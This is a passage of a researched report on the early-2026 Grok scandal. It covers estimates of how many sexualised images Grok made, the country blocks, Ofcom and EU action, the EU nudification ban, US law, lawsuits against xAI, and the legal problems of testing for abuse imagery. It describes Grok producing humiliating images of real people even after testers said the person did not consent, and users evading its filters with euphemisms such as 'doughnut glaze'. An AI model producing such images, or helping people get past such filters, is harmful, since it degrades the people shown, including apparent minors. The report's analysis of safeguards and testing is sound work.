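X held users responsible. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that X would punish people who got Grok to produce illegal material just as it punishes those who post such material themselves. Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and obeys the laws of each country or state, and that if hostile prompts get past its refusals, "we fix the bug immediately". When the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, raised the possibility of banning X, Musk said the government wanted "any excuse for censorship". xAI answered reporters' questions with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

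Stability AI had also argued that the user determines what a picture shows, and it could not see the requests people made to a downloaded model. Grok, however, ran on xAI's servers, and the company received every request, made the picture and published it under Grok's name. Suspending the user may deter others, but by then people have seen the picture.

On 14 January Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. This could be true and still not answer most of the complaints, which were about bikinis, underwear and transparent clothes. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) had already reported that Grok published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating its own policy against sexualising children.

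Censorship is a weak objection to a rule that Grok may not undress real people in photographs. The main lawful users who would lose out are those who want such a picture of themselves, and Grok cannot easily check whether a photograph shows the user or someone else. The objection has some merit against blocking a whole chatbot, which people also use for homework and news, or against banning all sexual pictures of invented adults.

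### How many images Grok made

| Source of the estimate | What it examined | Result | Extrapolation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | Grok's images over 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour | No, an average for one day |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days | Yes |
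| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children | Yes |
| A separate analysis | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | 2% appeared to show people aged 18 or younger | No |

Oh's figure is 84 times the combined output of the five largest deepfake websites. TechSpot also reports Oh's calculation that 85% of all Grok's images were sexualised. If that share applied to the same 24 hours, Grok made about 190,000 images that day, well under half the daily average of about 490,000 in Conger and colleagues' data. Oh may therefore have captured only part of the output, which would make the estimate of 6,700 an hour too low.

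Conger and colleagues took their total of 4.4 million posts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the posts, or about 1.8 million, contained sexual images of women.

The Center counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the underlying counts, which came from an AI-assisted analysis: 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, including 101 that probably showed children. The Center then scaled these up to its estimate of everything Grok had posted, about 4.62 million images. For the children, the calculation is

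$$4{,}620{,}000 \times \frac{101}{20{,}000} \approx 23{,}300$$

Another random sample might easily have contained anywhere from 81 to 121 such images, giving an estimate between about 19,000 and 28,000. That range accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes about age, which are likely when software and reviewers have to guess whether an altered picture shows a girl of 17 or a woman of 20.

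The 2% figure is not directly comparable with the Center's half of one per cent because it includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and pictures that were not sexual. Of the roughly 400 images, 30 showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Most of that sample also predates the surge that began on 31 December.

The three large estimates average about 6,700, 8,300 and 11,400 sexualised images an hour over the periods they cover. They are close, considering that Conger and colleagues counted only women and the Center counted everyone. None of them measures how many images were non-consensual. The Center's definition of a sexualised image would include a picture of an invented woman on a beach, or one that a man made of himself in a bikini as a joke.

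"Sexualised" and "undressed" are researchers' descriptions rather than legal categories, so the estimate of 23,000 is not a count of illegal images. Whether a picture legally counts as CSAM or intimate image abuse depends on the country and on exactly what it shows. For example, a law written for nudity may not cover a bikini edit, even if the edit humiliates a woman.

Most of these counts cover only what Grok's account posted in public. Wired reported that Grok's website and separate app were producing far more graphic material. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, recovered about 800 items and found that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. The 800 items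 were not a random sample, so the 10% figure is not a reliable estimate for the app as a whole, but both findings cast serious doubt on Musk's claim of "literally zero".

### From a paywall to a block on undressing

X first restricted Grok on 9 January (the 8th, according to Conger and colleagues), when it stopped Grok's account from making images for people who did not pay. They instead got a link to "subscribe to unlock these features". The number of images fell a great deal, but Futurism points out that subscribers could still undress people and that Grok's website still produced explicit images for free. X's "Edit image" button also remained open to all users.

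Critics said the company was charging for abuse. Charging does give some protection, because it deters people acting on a whim and a payment card makes users easier to trace. But it protects only against people who won't pay, and it gave those willing to pay a new reason to subscribe.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X announced two broader rules on 14 January. Grok's account on X would no longer alter pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also refuse to generate pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing where such pictures are illegal.

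The second rule leaves a gap, according to The Media Leader. If Grok applies the law of the user's location, a man in a permissive country can still generate undressed images of a woman in a strict one. Users also got around Grok's filters. When it blocked requests to cover people in semen, they asked for "doughnut glaze" instead.

Blocking by country fits Musk's stated principle that Grok obeys local law. It also means that xAI promised protection only where failing to provide it could have legal consequences for the company, even though a picture can humiliate a woman whatever the law is where the user lives.

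### Countries that blocked Grok

| Country | Blocked | Restored | What the company offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | X had announced its new restrictions by then |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Additional safety measures |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | Removal of specific tools |

Japan took a milder approach. On 9 January its government summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary and gave them written questions, but a week later it had received no answer. Japan's AI law contains no explicit penalties. X was dealing with many governments that week, so its silence may have been due to disorganisation, but countries that had blocked Grok had some leverage because they could offer to restore access.

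Governments lifted the blocks after 5, 12 and 22 days, based on the company's promises. Once access is back, a government has to test the product continually or wait for the next complaint. It can still block the product again, which gives the company some reason to keep its promises.

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) called the measures of 14 January "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open.

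### Apple and Google as enforcers

On 15 January a campaign called Get Grok Gone delivered letters asking Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores. It argued that the stores' rules prohibit non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material, and that both companies were profiting from this content. The letters arrived the day after X announced its block on undressing edits, so they cannot have caused it, though Apple or Google may have pressed X in private.

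An app store can cut off an app's new phone users within hours, without a court's permission. But its incentives differ from those of the card processor that dropped Civitai. Stores earn commission on subscriptions sold through apps, so they earn more from popular apps. Google also sells a competing chatbot, and Musk had already claimed that the major players were colluding against Grok. If Google had removed the app, Musk could have presented a safety decision as an attack on a competitor.

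Removing the Grok app would also have been an incomplete fix, because Grok's website would have kept working, and so would the editor inside X unless the stores removed X too. Removing X would have punished millions of people who use it for other purposes. The stores did not take the easier step of removing only the Grok app during the surge, when Siddiqui and colleagues found it among the ten most popular free apps in Apple's store.

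### Tests after the restrictions

Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January Grok's account largely ignored public requests for bikinis, although it still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to the app or the website, where users could keep making sexual pictures in private.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They told Grok that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions.

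| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases in which Grok produced the requested picture, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade someone. One reporter in London told Grok that a male colleague had suffered abuse as a child and "DEFINITELY doesn't consent". Grok produced two pictures of the man in a small bikini, covered in oil.

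The fall from 82% to 67% may reflect a change by xAI, but with so few requests it could also be chance. Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. The other failures included no response, generic error messages and pictures of different people, so some may have been faults rather than safeguards.

Three competitors, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, refused every identical or near-identical request, so refusing was technically possible. The reporters made refusal easy by stating that nobody had consented. A real abuser would probably not mention consent, and the other chatbots may refuse such requests less often.

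The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which American law on intimate images might cover. Many of their pictures, though degrading, were therefore not clearly illegal in the United States. A lawyer told them that users in Britain can be prosecuted for creating non-consensual sexualised images.

xAI later restricted Grok's image feature further. By 19 March both the app and the website offered it only to subscribers. In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Privacy law suits the depicted person's position fairly well, because it protects people whose data a company handles whether or not they are its customers. Reports that month still described people using Grok to make sexual deepfakes, but a report that something still happens gives no rate to compare with the 67% of January.

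### Ofcom's investigation by October 2026

Ofcom had trouble investigating the part of Grok that was most permissive in the January tests. In February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The Online Safety Act covers X because its users share content with each other, but someone who makes a picture alone in a chatbot app has not yet shared it. Later that month Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok on X, in which its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices.

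On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that pornography behind X's age checks had remained visible in some circumstances to accounts that had not proved their age. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content. It had not yet decided whether X had broken the law and planned another update before the end of the year.

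The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which reported on Ofcom's October update, said that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people who had not consented. It credits this line to Reuters, and the wording matches the Reuters reporters' tests from January. Ofcom's case page contains no such finding, so the October update is not evidence that Grok was still producing these images in October.

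Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reports that the Grok app now prevents users with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography. This isn't evidence that Grok had stopped undressing people. Users can get round the block with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, and the block may miss bikini edits, which many people would not call pornography.

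### Did permissiveness pay?

Grok had long ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps, which bothered Musk, but in January 2026 it entered the top ten. The analytics firm Sensor Tower told Siddiqui and colleagues that average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than over the same days in December. On 6 January, X's head of product said, without mentioning the images, that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

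All of this happened during the scandal, but the undressing may not have caused it. Musk was promoting a new Grok model at the same time, and the editor had only just become available to everyone on X. Traffic on a social network also follows the news, and people who read about Grok may have downloaded it out of curiosity rather than to undress anyone. If so, the publicity attracted these users, and they might have used a stricter product too.

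From 9 January, people who did not pay could no longer get pictures from Grok's account on X but could still use the free app, so the paywall may also have led some of them to download it. An average over nineteen days combines all these possible effects. Daily figures would help to separate them, especially if they showed what happened after 31 December, 9 January and 14 January, and how other chatbots did on the same days.

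Free downloads also do not necessarily produce much income. Suppose, with invented figures, that the scandal brought Grok 2 million extra downloads and that 1% of those users subscribed for six months at 25 pounds a month. That would bring in 3 million pounds. Ofcom can fine X up to 18 million pounds or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Even if the maximum fine were 18 million pounds, the subscriptions would be worth the risk only if the company thought the chance of receiving it was below one in six. Other countries' penalties, legal fees and lost advertising would lower that threshold.

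The definite consequences by autumn 2026 were three short national blocks, a privacy finding in Canada, and extensive legal work. California's attorney general, two British regulators, Ireland's data protection authority and the European Commission (under the EU's Digital Services Act) had all opened investigations, and people depicted in Grok's images had sued. Advertisers and business customers may also have left, but the traffic figures would not reflect that. The gains came within days, whereas Ofcom still had no provisional decision after nine months, and a company that badly wants immediate growth will give little weight to a possible fine next year.

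Subscriptions may also be the wrong measure, because investors often value a young technology company by its growth. French prosecutors suspect that the controversy was meant to raise the company's value. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February in an investigation that had begun with other allegations, and summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, which he did not attend. The timing of the traffic surge is equally consistent with a planned or an unplanned scandal, so prosecutors would need evidence such as internal messages from before the surge to show intent. SpaceX bought xAI around the same time, but the price of that deal would be weak evidence of what the scandal was worth to outside investors, because Musk controlled both companies.

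ChatGPT and Gemini also ranked in the top ten while refusing all the reporters' requests, so a chatbot can be popular without undressing people. A challenger may still have more to gain from notoriety than an established leader. Most people already knew about ChatGPT, and a scandal on this scale could have driven away schools and employers that pay for it. xAI had fewer such customers to lose and needed attention for Grok.

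xAI's own decisions suggest that it did not think all of this permissiveness worth keeping. Within about two weeks of the surge it gave up the public undressing replies, which every journalist and regulator could see, and it later advertised for safety staff. In late January its app was still producing most of the humiliating pictures that the Reuters reporters asked for in private.

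## Laws and lawsuits that move the cost to providers, 2025 and 2026

When a man uses a chatbot to undress a colleague in a photo and posts the result, a law can punish him, make the platform remove the picture, or penalise the company whose model produced it. American and British legislators first targeted users and platforms. The EU ban on nudification systems and several American lawsuits against xAI mainly target the company that provides the model.

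| Rule | Whom it binds | What it gives a provider reason to build |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act: offences | People who publish intimate images or threaten to | Little, beyond records that link an image to an account |
| US Take It Down Act: removal | Platforms that host users' posts | A reporting form and software that finds copies |
| UK offences of creating and sharing | Users | Little, beyond the same records |
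| UK offences on nudification tools | People who make or supply the tools | Checks on what business customers do with a model |
| EU ban | Providers, and organisations that use the systems | Filters, refusal training and quick repairs |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | A risk assessment of new features |
| Lawsuits against xAI | The provider | Safer design and more accurate marketing |

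### Users who make or share the images

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is a real photograph or an AI forgery. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors also have to prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime, but the Act does not punish someone who makes one and keeps it.

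The Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes most bikini edits. The Act also covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture. A defendant might therefore argue that a visible AI logo takes a fake nude outside the Act, even though the logo does little to reduce the harm to the woman shown.

*US Conviction, EU Prohibition*, a post on the blog of the technology company Tech Jacks Solutions, reports that American prosecutors won their first conviction under a federal law on AI-generated intimate images while the EU was still negotiating its ban.

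Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since February 2026, even if nobody else sees the image. Britain has since added offences for people who make or supply nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives guidance to police on these offences. They threaten operators of nudification sites more than OpenAI or Google, whose products have other purposes.

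Punishing users helps the people depicted if it deters enough users. But it barely changes a provider's finances, because the provider keeps the subscription fee even when the user goes to prison.

### Platforms that spread them

The Take It Down Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to report intimate images. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty covers deepfakes, according to official advice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty and can seek more than $53,000 per violation.

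The FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites by 20 May, according to Newsroom America. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC invites people to report any platform that misses the deadline.

The 48 hours begin only when the depicted person, or someone acting for her, finds the picture and reports it. If several strangers edited a woman's photograph with Grok during the January surge, she would have had to find each result. The Act also protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, so the platform is safer removing a picture when in doubt, and a false report can take down a lawful image.

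X is covered because it hosts users' posts. A chatbot app where one person makes pictures in private is not that kind of forum, so the removal duty gives its provider no reason to refuse to make them.

SCL's *This week's Tech-law round-up* describes a British proposal to spare victims from having to search repeatedly for images. Someone would report an image once, several platforms would remove it, and software would delete it whenever anyone uploaded it again. The government also planned to make creating or sharing non-consensual intimate images a "priority offence", which would place stronger duties on platforms under the Online Safety Act. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of these images.

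Fingerprint matching works well for a stolen photograph, which changes little as people share it. It works less well for AI images, because a user can generate twenty different fakes from one photograph in a few minutes, and a fingerprint of the first will not necessarily match the other nineteen. A filter on the generator would stop all twenty. ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* similarly distinguishes the FTC and Ofcom, which deal with posted content, from the EU, which decided to regulate the systems that create it.

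### What the EU ban prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden AI practices. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, said it would stop the images "at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

A picture falls under the main prohibition if it meets four conditions:

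1. It is realistic. The person's face or body has to look credible, but the setting can be absurd.
2. It shows a real person whom someone could identify.
3. It shows intimate parts (genitals, anus, pubic area, bare buttocks or bare female breasts) or sexually explicit activity.
4. The person did not explicitly consent to the making of that picture.

A separate prohibition covers CSAM, including wholly synthetic images, and consent makes no difference there.

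The third condition leaves out much of what Grok posted on X in January. The regulation's recitals (introductory notes) exclude realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are covered. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok that month did not ask for full nudity, so the ban would probably not cover most of the 74 humiliating pictures they obtained. It might still cover a picture of someone in a very small bikini if enough of the buttocks were bare. The ban would apply much more clearly to the more graphic images from Grok's app.

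A provider breaks the ban if it puts a system on the EU market whose intended purpose is to make such pictures, such as a nudification site. It also breaks the ban if the pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system, such as a general-purpose image generator, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second rule can also protect a user from an unwanted image. The writer who asked Photo AI for a portrait in yoga clothes and got a topless one had not consented to that image. If other customers could expect the same result and the company had no adequate check, the company could break the ban even if no user wanted nudity. The writer would not break it herself, because the ban applies to users only when their purpose is to make such images.

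The EU ban on AI nudification apps applies to use by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) is therefore too broad in saying that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to undress someone. The definition covers a studio that uses AI to undress its models in photos without permission, but usually not a teenager who does it to a classmate. The teenager's case falls under national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the most harmful cases of publishing sexual deepfakes.

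### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The European Union gives examples of suitable safeguards in the recitals. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and finished pictures, detecting abuse, and acting on reports from the public. These cover most of the points where a hosted provider can step in.

Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden pictures. The recitals are a little more lenient: measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the pictures or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Providers must also account for foreseeable workarounds, such as one user's writing "doughnut glaze" when Grok blocked a more explicit phrase, and correct misuse that they observe or hear about.

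Because of the reference to the state of the art, a company that improves its filter now raises the legal standard for its competitors. In a January test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every request of the kind that Grok usually fulfilled. If a regulator repeated the test with requests for nudity and got the same result, xAI could hardly argue that refusal was beyond current technology.

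Neither the article nor the recitals give a maximum failure rate. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed an unsafe picture for 0.52% of hostile sexual prompts. At that rate, a million such prompts would produce 5,200 unsafe pictures, though not all of them would show a real person. A regulator could consider this excellent compared with other systems, or inadequate because of the number of unsafe pictures.

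The European Commission began consulting on draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers have to follow the ban without the Commission's detailed interpretation until it publishes a final version.

Even with a precise number, the ban would not fine a provider for harmful pictures that get past adequate safeguards, and the people in those pictures would still bear the loss. A stricter rule that charged the provider for every harmful picture would give it reason to keep improving its safeguards, but also to refuse anything that remotely resembled nudity. Legislators chose the milder rule, and in the recitals they defend it as a proportionate limit on free expression and business.

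### Models that people can download

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not from the ban in Article 5, so Black Forest Labs and Stability AI cannot rely on an open licence alone. But the ban applies to AI "systems", and under the Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A company that publishes only the weights can argue that it has not supplied a system. That argument is much weaker if the company also supplies software ready to make pictures.

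For covered systems, much depends on the phrase "without requiring significant technical modification". People running the original Stable Diffusion on a home computer could switch off its safety checker by changing a little code, which is hard to call significant. Retraining a model on thousands of explicit pictures is more likely to count. Li and colleagues' defence withstood retraining on up to about 2,000 pictures, so a provider that used it could argue that only a significant modification had defeated its safeguards. Before the ban, companies had almost no financial reason to pay for such protection.

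In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, supported action against sexual deepfakes but worried about open-source projects. It wanted providers to be free of liability when someone jailbreaks or misuses their system, as long as they had taken proper precautions and had not explicitly facilitated the images. The final text mostly matches this position. Providers are still expected to respond when people get round the safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable given how they released the system.

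That is sensible, because Stability AI cannot recall a file from someone's laptop. It can fix the next version, warn hosting sites and withdraw the old download, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the ban is likely to have the least effect on private use of downloaded models, which providers control least. A person who privately combines an old model with a variant that imitates a colleague is not a deployer, and the two companies or hobbyists who supplied the parts can each say that their part had a lawful use.

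### A fine that is largest for mid-sized companies

The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Larger companies face whichever is higher, while small and medium-sized ones face whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains. With $T$ as turnover in millions of euros, the maximum is

$$F = \begin{cases} \min(35,\ 0.07\,T) & \text{for small and medium-sized companies} \\ \max(35,\ 0.07\,T) & \text{for larger ones} \end{cases}$$

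| Invented company | Turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification site | €400,000 | €28,000 | 7% |
| Small image service | €40 million | €2.8 million | 7% |
| Mid-sized provider | €200 million | €35 million | 17.5% |
| Technology giant | €100 billion | €7 billion | 7% |

The first row is close to a real case. Indicator's highest estimate of the revenue of 85 nudification sites averages about 424,000 dollars a year per site. A fine of 7% of that would be about 30,000 dollars, or less than four weeks' sales. If a site's owner expected a one in ten chance of a fine each year, the expected cost would be 0.7% of revenue. The owner would probably treat this as an ordinary expense, and the authorities might not be able to find the owner to impose the fine.

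Other powers matter more against these sites. Euronews (2026) reports that national authorities can remove an unsafe product from the EU market. Countries can also prosecute operators under criminal law. Stanciuc writes that on the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services and what they had done about it. A site loses far more than 7% of its sales if nobody can find it through a search engine, an advertisement or an app store.

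The fine is large enough to influence a general-purpose provider's decisions. A company with 100 billion euros in turnover that estimated a 1% chance of receiving the maximum fine would have an expected cost of 70 million euros, enough to pay for a very large safety team. The real chance could be higher or lower, depending on the regulators.

National authorities are the main enforcers, but the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. The Commission also supervises systems embedded in a very large platform or search engine. As a result, Google or xAI should not face 27 different interpretations of the law, and national authorities should handle the small sites.

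Not all of those authorities were ready. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reports that, before Parliament's vote in June, one national regulator said the division of work between national regulators and the AI Office was not fully settled.

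### The lawsuits against xAI

The person in the picture can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, and can receive money from the lawsuit, whereas a fine goes to the state.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. Her main claim is that Grok is defectively designed. In many American states, a plaintiff making this claim has to show that a safer design was feasible and would have prevented the harm. St. Clair does not need to prove that anyone at xAI wanted the pictures. The refusals by ChatGPT and Gemini are useful evidence that a safer design was feasible. So is xAI's own decision to block undressing edits on X after the scandal, if the court admits it.

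xAI responded by suing St. Clair in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there. This argument is available only because St. Clair was also a user. A woman who never opened an account has agreed to no terms, so in this one respect the law may treat her better than a customer.

Teenagers in Tennessee sued over sexual images that someone had made from ordinary photographs of them, allegedly with xAI's technology. The case concerns whether the company must share responsibility with the person who wrote the prompts. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites two further accusations in American litigation, that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and that it left out "industry-standard guardrails". Vergnolle, writing in December 2026, still presents both as allegations.

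Baltimore relied on consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises an assistant as safe while knowing that it generates images of real people undressed, a city can sue without identifying a particular victim. But the provider can address a deception claim either by making the product safer or by no longer describing it as safe. Only a finding that the practice itself was unfair would rule out the second option.

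### Whether Section 230 protects a provider's own output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is internet companies' main legal defence in the United States. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a man uploads a fake nude to X that he made at home, X can usually rely on Section 230 to defend against a private lawsuit.

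Section 230 defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. When Grok generates the naked body in a picture, xAI's model creates the harmful part. Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and generating the body seems a clear example. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces.

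xAI can reply that the user chose the victim, supplied the photograph and asked for the bikini, and that Grok was a neutral tool like a photo editor. That is more persuasive for software that blindly carries out a brushstroke than for a service that interprets three words and invents the rest. xAI could also have declined, which a paintbrush cannot do.

A claim about a product's design may avoid the problem. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a driver's speed, because their claim concerned Snap's duty as a product designer, not what it had published. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. These rulings help the plaintiffs but don't settle the matter, because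 neither case involved an AI-generated nude.

If courts refuse Section 230 protection, the $L$ in the earlier example rises for every American provider, including those that no regulator has noticed. If courts grant it, people depicted in the images will depend on public authorities, because suing the anonymous user is seldom worthwhile. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions.

### X's risk reports and the Digital Services Act

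The EU's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess each year the serious risks that arise from their service and its "related systems", and to reduce those risks. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk.

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, distinguished three variants of Grok, and concluded that it was either part of X's own service or a related system and that X should have assessed it. X might object that Grok belonged to a different company. Vergnolle's conclusion is convincing for the version that replied to posts, because users summoned Grok inside X, and it took photographs from X and published the results there. The conclusion is less obvious for Grok's separate website.

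The reports also treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. One called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. Those controls mostly recognised known images, while Grok could make new ones. Vergnolle treats the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children as a count of CSAM. The evidence doesn't show that all of them were CSAM, but even a small fraction of that number would be hard to reconcile with "low risk".

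European regulators almost immediately opened investigations into X under this Act and under data protection law, according to *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026). On 3 December, more than ten months after opening its Digital Services Act case on Grok, the Commission had not reached a decision. An earlier case against X, over issues such as its paid blue ticks, took almost two years and ended in December 2025 with a fine of 120 million euros. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

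X's omission also affects the new ban. When an AI system is embedded in a very large platform, the European Union expects regulators to look first at the platform's Digital Services Act risk assessment. If X can leave Grok out of that assessment, the AI Office has to start its own investigation from scratch. The office has the power to do so, but a company should not be able to gain time by leaving its own product out of the assessment.

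### Testing for images that nobody may possess

The obvious way to test whether a model can produce CSAM is to prompt the model for it. In the United States, a tester who succeeds has created an illegal image, and federal law has no general exception for safety research. One narrow defence covers people who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. In a hypothetical example, if a company sends its model 1,000 test prompts and the filters fail on 1%, the company has ten illegal images, too many for that defence. This legal risk gives companies a reason not to test.

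A provider that finds apparent CSAM must report it, and a plaintiff may use the provider's test results in court to show that it knew about a flaw and released the product anyway. A provider that wants only to protect itself may therefore prefer not to measure the problem, much as companies had little incentive to check LAION-5B for abuse images.

Providers can test indirectly by checking separately whether a model draws children and whether it draws adult nudity, or by studying a harmless combination, as Creţu and colleagues did. Such tests give good evidence of whether the model can combine two things it has learned, but weaker evidence of whether a particular prompt gets past all the filters, which is what an abuser will try to find out.

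The EU ban, by contrast, gives providers a reason to test their safeguards, which must work "demonstrably". That is difficult to show without testing. The European Union therefore states in a recital that the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. However, this exception depends on a defence in national law, so companies cannot rely on it in countries whose criminal law has no such defence. In November 2025, the British government proposed a more direct solution, legislation to let authorised AI companies and child-protection groups test models for this material.

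In the foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), two state officials who lead an American task force on AI call for several layers of protection that companies keep adapting as abuse changes. Without legal permission to test the complete system, a company can add layers but will learn which ones fail mainly from real abuse. A safe harbour for testers would do very little harm to depicted children if it covered only approved organisations, required secure deletion and banned any other use of the images.

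### Vague standards and lawful nudity

Some critics of these laws want narrower ones. Minnesota passed its own law against nudification technology, and xAI, which the law was meant to restrain, sued to block it under the First Amendment. Masnick (2026) calls nudification apps bad and thinks Grok deserves to be shunned, but considers the Minnesota law badly drafted, far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

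The EU text addresses part of this objection by exempting cartoons, invented people, consensual pictures, medical images and edits that do not increase nudity, such as brightening a photograph. It also allows services intended to make intimate images, provided they can reliably collect and prove the consent of the person shown. Mastercard has a similar rule for adult websites.

These exemptions allow a provider to make lawful pictures but do not require it to. At the hypothetical price of 4 cents a picture used earlier, a million lawful nudes would earn a provider 40,000 dollars, which would not pay for a system that checks whether each face belongs to a real person. Refusing all nudity is cheaper and carries no risk of a fine. An artist who draws nudes of imaginary people may well lose access to another service because of the ban, but the additional loss is probably small because most large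 hosted services refused such requests before any law required it.

The vagueness of "reasonable and adequate" is harder to avoid. With a fixed list of safeguards, companies would know exactly what to build, but the list would be out of date as soon as users found a way round it. The present wording favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and extensive tests. The Commission could help smaller ones by naming a few measures it will normally accept, such as a block on all edits that expose a real person's body.

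Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing law. That doubt is justified for Grok on X, because the Digital Services Act already covered the platform and was not limited to images of bare skin. A prompt decision under the Act would have put pressure on xAI months before the ban existed. But the Act's heaviest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million users in the EU, so they do not cover ordinary nudification sites, and the ban fills that gap.

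### Has any rule changed what providers do?

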